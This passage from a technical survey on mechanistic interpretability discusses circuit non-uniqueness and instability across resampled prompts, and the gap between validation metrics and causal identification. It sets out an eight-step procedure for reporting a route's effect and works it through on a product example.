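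They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match had to hold even when they changed the values of those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuits with interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

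These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the circuits only had to work with everything else deleted. Passing this test shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that the intact network relies on it. In the saturating example, A's route and B's route are each sufficient alone. The question of which circuit computes XOR has many answers, but path-specific effects are still unambiguous because we can compute each one exactly.

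More tests can narrow down the answers. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits tied for the best score, both at restoring the behaviour when denoised and at disrupting it when noised. Patching everything outside each circuit broke the tie, because this had little effect on the behaviour for only one of them. But versions of that circuit with the same nodes and different edges still scored identically. In the saturating example, patching everything outside A's route would show that the route isn't the whole explanation, since denoising B restores the output without A.

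In language models, the circuit a search finds can also depend on the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues (2026) tested this on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They made 100 datasets by sampling prompts with replacement from the original dataset, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number of edges in either.

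The random draws gave an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of the same size with this overlap share 72% of their edges. New datasets from the same source gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. The overlap may be lower for the random draws partly because each one leaves out, on average, more than a third of the original prompts.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. But the two circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%.

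Méloux and colleagues caution that this instability doesn't prove that many circuits are equally valid. Some of it comes from limited data and gradient-based estimates of effects. The search also keeps or drops each edge based on a threshold, so a tiny change in score can add or remove an edge near it. A route may therefore have a stable score even if the circuit around it is unstable. They recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average of at least 0.8 to be called stable, and all three averages above are lower than that.

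### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers routinely confuse two kinds of support for a causal claim. A validation metric, such as faithfulness, measures what changed when researchers intervened. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that change supports a claim about a particular mechanism. "Validation is not identification," they write. They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

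- The circuit includes all the causal pathways.
- Patching doesn't activate dormant pathways.
- The metric captures the behaviour of interest.

The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP passes a validation test, since patching it changes the output as intended, but it violates the second assumption.

Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers stated such assumptions. Six discussed some of their assumptions, but none had a section devoted to them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Lin and Liu counted between 19 and 26 of these papers as using a validation metric in place of an argument for identification. The range depends on how they settled disagreements between the coders.

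Zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it appears. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu searched the main text of the first ten papers, but only one person coded them. They chose their sample deliberately, not at random, and they don't present it as an estimate of how common the problem is. They also get some details wrong. For example, they write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the IOI circuit has 26. They also write that about a third of the features in Leask and colleagues' larger dictionary were missing from the smaller one, but the count given earlier is 43%.

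Lin and Liu take their model from economics, where researchers usually can't run the experiment they want and must rely on assumptions. Interpretability researchers are in a better position because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction*, we can measure and manipulate a network's internal variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of the weather, a brain or an economy. We therefore need no identification assumption to measure a route's effect on given inputs, and we can test some of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list. Patching everything outside a circuit shows how much the circuit leaves out, and comparing the neurons active in a patched run with those active on normal prompts can expose a dormant pathway.

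These experiments still can't show that a result will hold on prompts nobody has tried, or that one set of components is the only correct one. A claim such as "this is how the model finds the name" goes beyond the measured effects, so it is reasonable to ask for the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They exempt papers that make no causal claims, and they recognise that the new sections could become boilerplate.

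A route's effect is a fact about the model, but readers can't tell which effect a report describes unless the report states the choices behind its score.

### A procedure for reporting a route

The procedure below is a synthesis. No single source sets it out, but each step draws on work described here or in earlier sections.

1. Name the components, both inputs and the output measure. For learned features, name the dictionary too, because Leask and colleagues showed how much features differ between dictionaries. Heimersheim and Nanda explained why the second input determines which components patching can detect.
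2. Say whether the route is a set of edges or one complete path, a distinction that comes from Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen. A single path may need its own copy of the input, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tree.
3. Choose the background, meaning the values that everything off the route carries. In Pearl's definition they come from one of the two inputs. If the experiment also freezes attention patterns or pins backup components, say so.
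4. Measure the effect in both directions, by switching the route on in the counterfactual run and off in the clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two directions measure different quantities for a component, and the same reasoning applies to a route with its own copy of the input.
5. Report the difference between the two scores as interaction, following Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Give the spread across prompts as well as the average, since Méloux and colleagues found that it can be large.
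6. Switch off all the reported routes together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' theorem, any difference comes from interactions among the routes.
7. Test the claim with an intervention that played no part in finding the route. This could be a partial change, or the same change in another context, as Grant and colleagues advise. For a route through a direction inside an MLP, also use Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part that the output weights ignore.
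8. State what result would change the conclusion, as Lin and Liu recommend.

For ten routes, steps 4 to 6 take 23 runs for each pair of prompts: two ordinary runs, two patched runs for each route, and one run with all ten routes switched off. Estimating the uncertainty of the average scores by resampling the prompts takes no extra runs, because each pair's scores stay the same. Testing the stability of a whole circuit takes more computation, because the researcher has to repeat the search on every resampled dataset. Someone who uses a graph only to suggest hypotheses can skip most of these steps, provided they don't present its scores as the sizes of effects.

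### The procedure on the product example

Suppose the components are A and B, and the output measure is Y = A + B + 2AB. Both components are 0 on the counterfactual input and 1 on the clean input, so Y goes from 0 to 4. We want the effect of the route through A, and since only one path goes through A, it makes no difference whether we specify edges or a path. The background is the value that B's route carries.

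Each of the two routes scores 1 when we switch it on with the other off, and 3 when we switch it off with the other on, so the interaction is 2. Switching both off removes 4, not 6, so we can't add the scores to get the joint effect.

For step 7, we need a prediction about a run we haven't used. The four runs don't show how large A's effect is when B is between 0 and 1. If the interaction grows in proportion to B, A's effect should be 2 when B is ½. If the interaction appears suddenly at some threshold, A's effect should be either 1 or 3. With B set to ½, switching A off lowers Y from 2½ to ½, a fall of 2, which supports proportional growth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a similar test on six heads of the IOI circuit. As they moved each head's activation gradually from its clean value to its counterfactual one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

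A fall of 1 or 3 would have refuted the claim that the interaction is proportional to B. The scores would change if the counterfactual left B at 1 or if we merged A and B into one component.

A linearised graph that freezes B in the product term gives A's route a score of 3 and B's route a score of 1. The table compares the claim these scores suggest with the claim the procedure supports.

| Claim suggested by the route scores alone | Claim supported by the procedure |
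|---|---|
| A contributes 3 of the 4 units of output, and B contributes 1. | When A and B go from 0 to 1 and raise Y from 0 to 4, A's route adds 1 if B's route carries its counterfactual value and 3 if it carries its clean value, and the difference of 2 is an interaction between them. |

A reader could wrongly conclude from the first claim that removing B from the clean run would lower Y by only 1. The reader can work out the actual fall of 3 from the second claim, by adding the 1 that B contributes alone to the interaction of 2.
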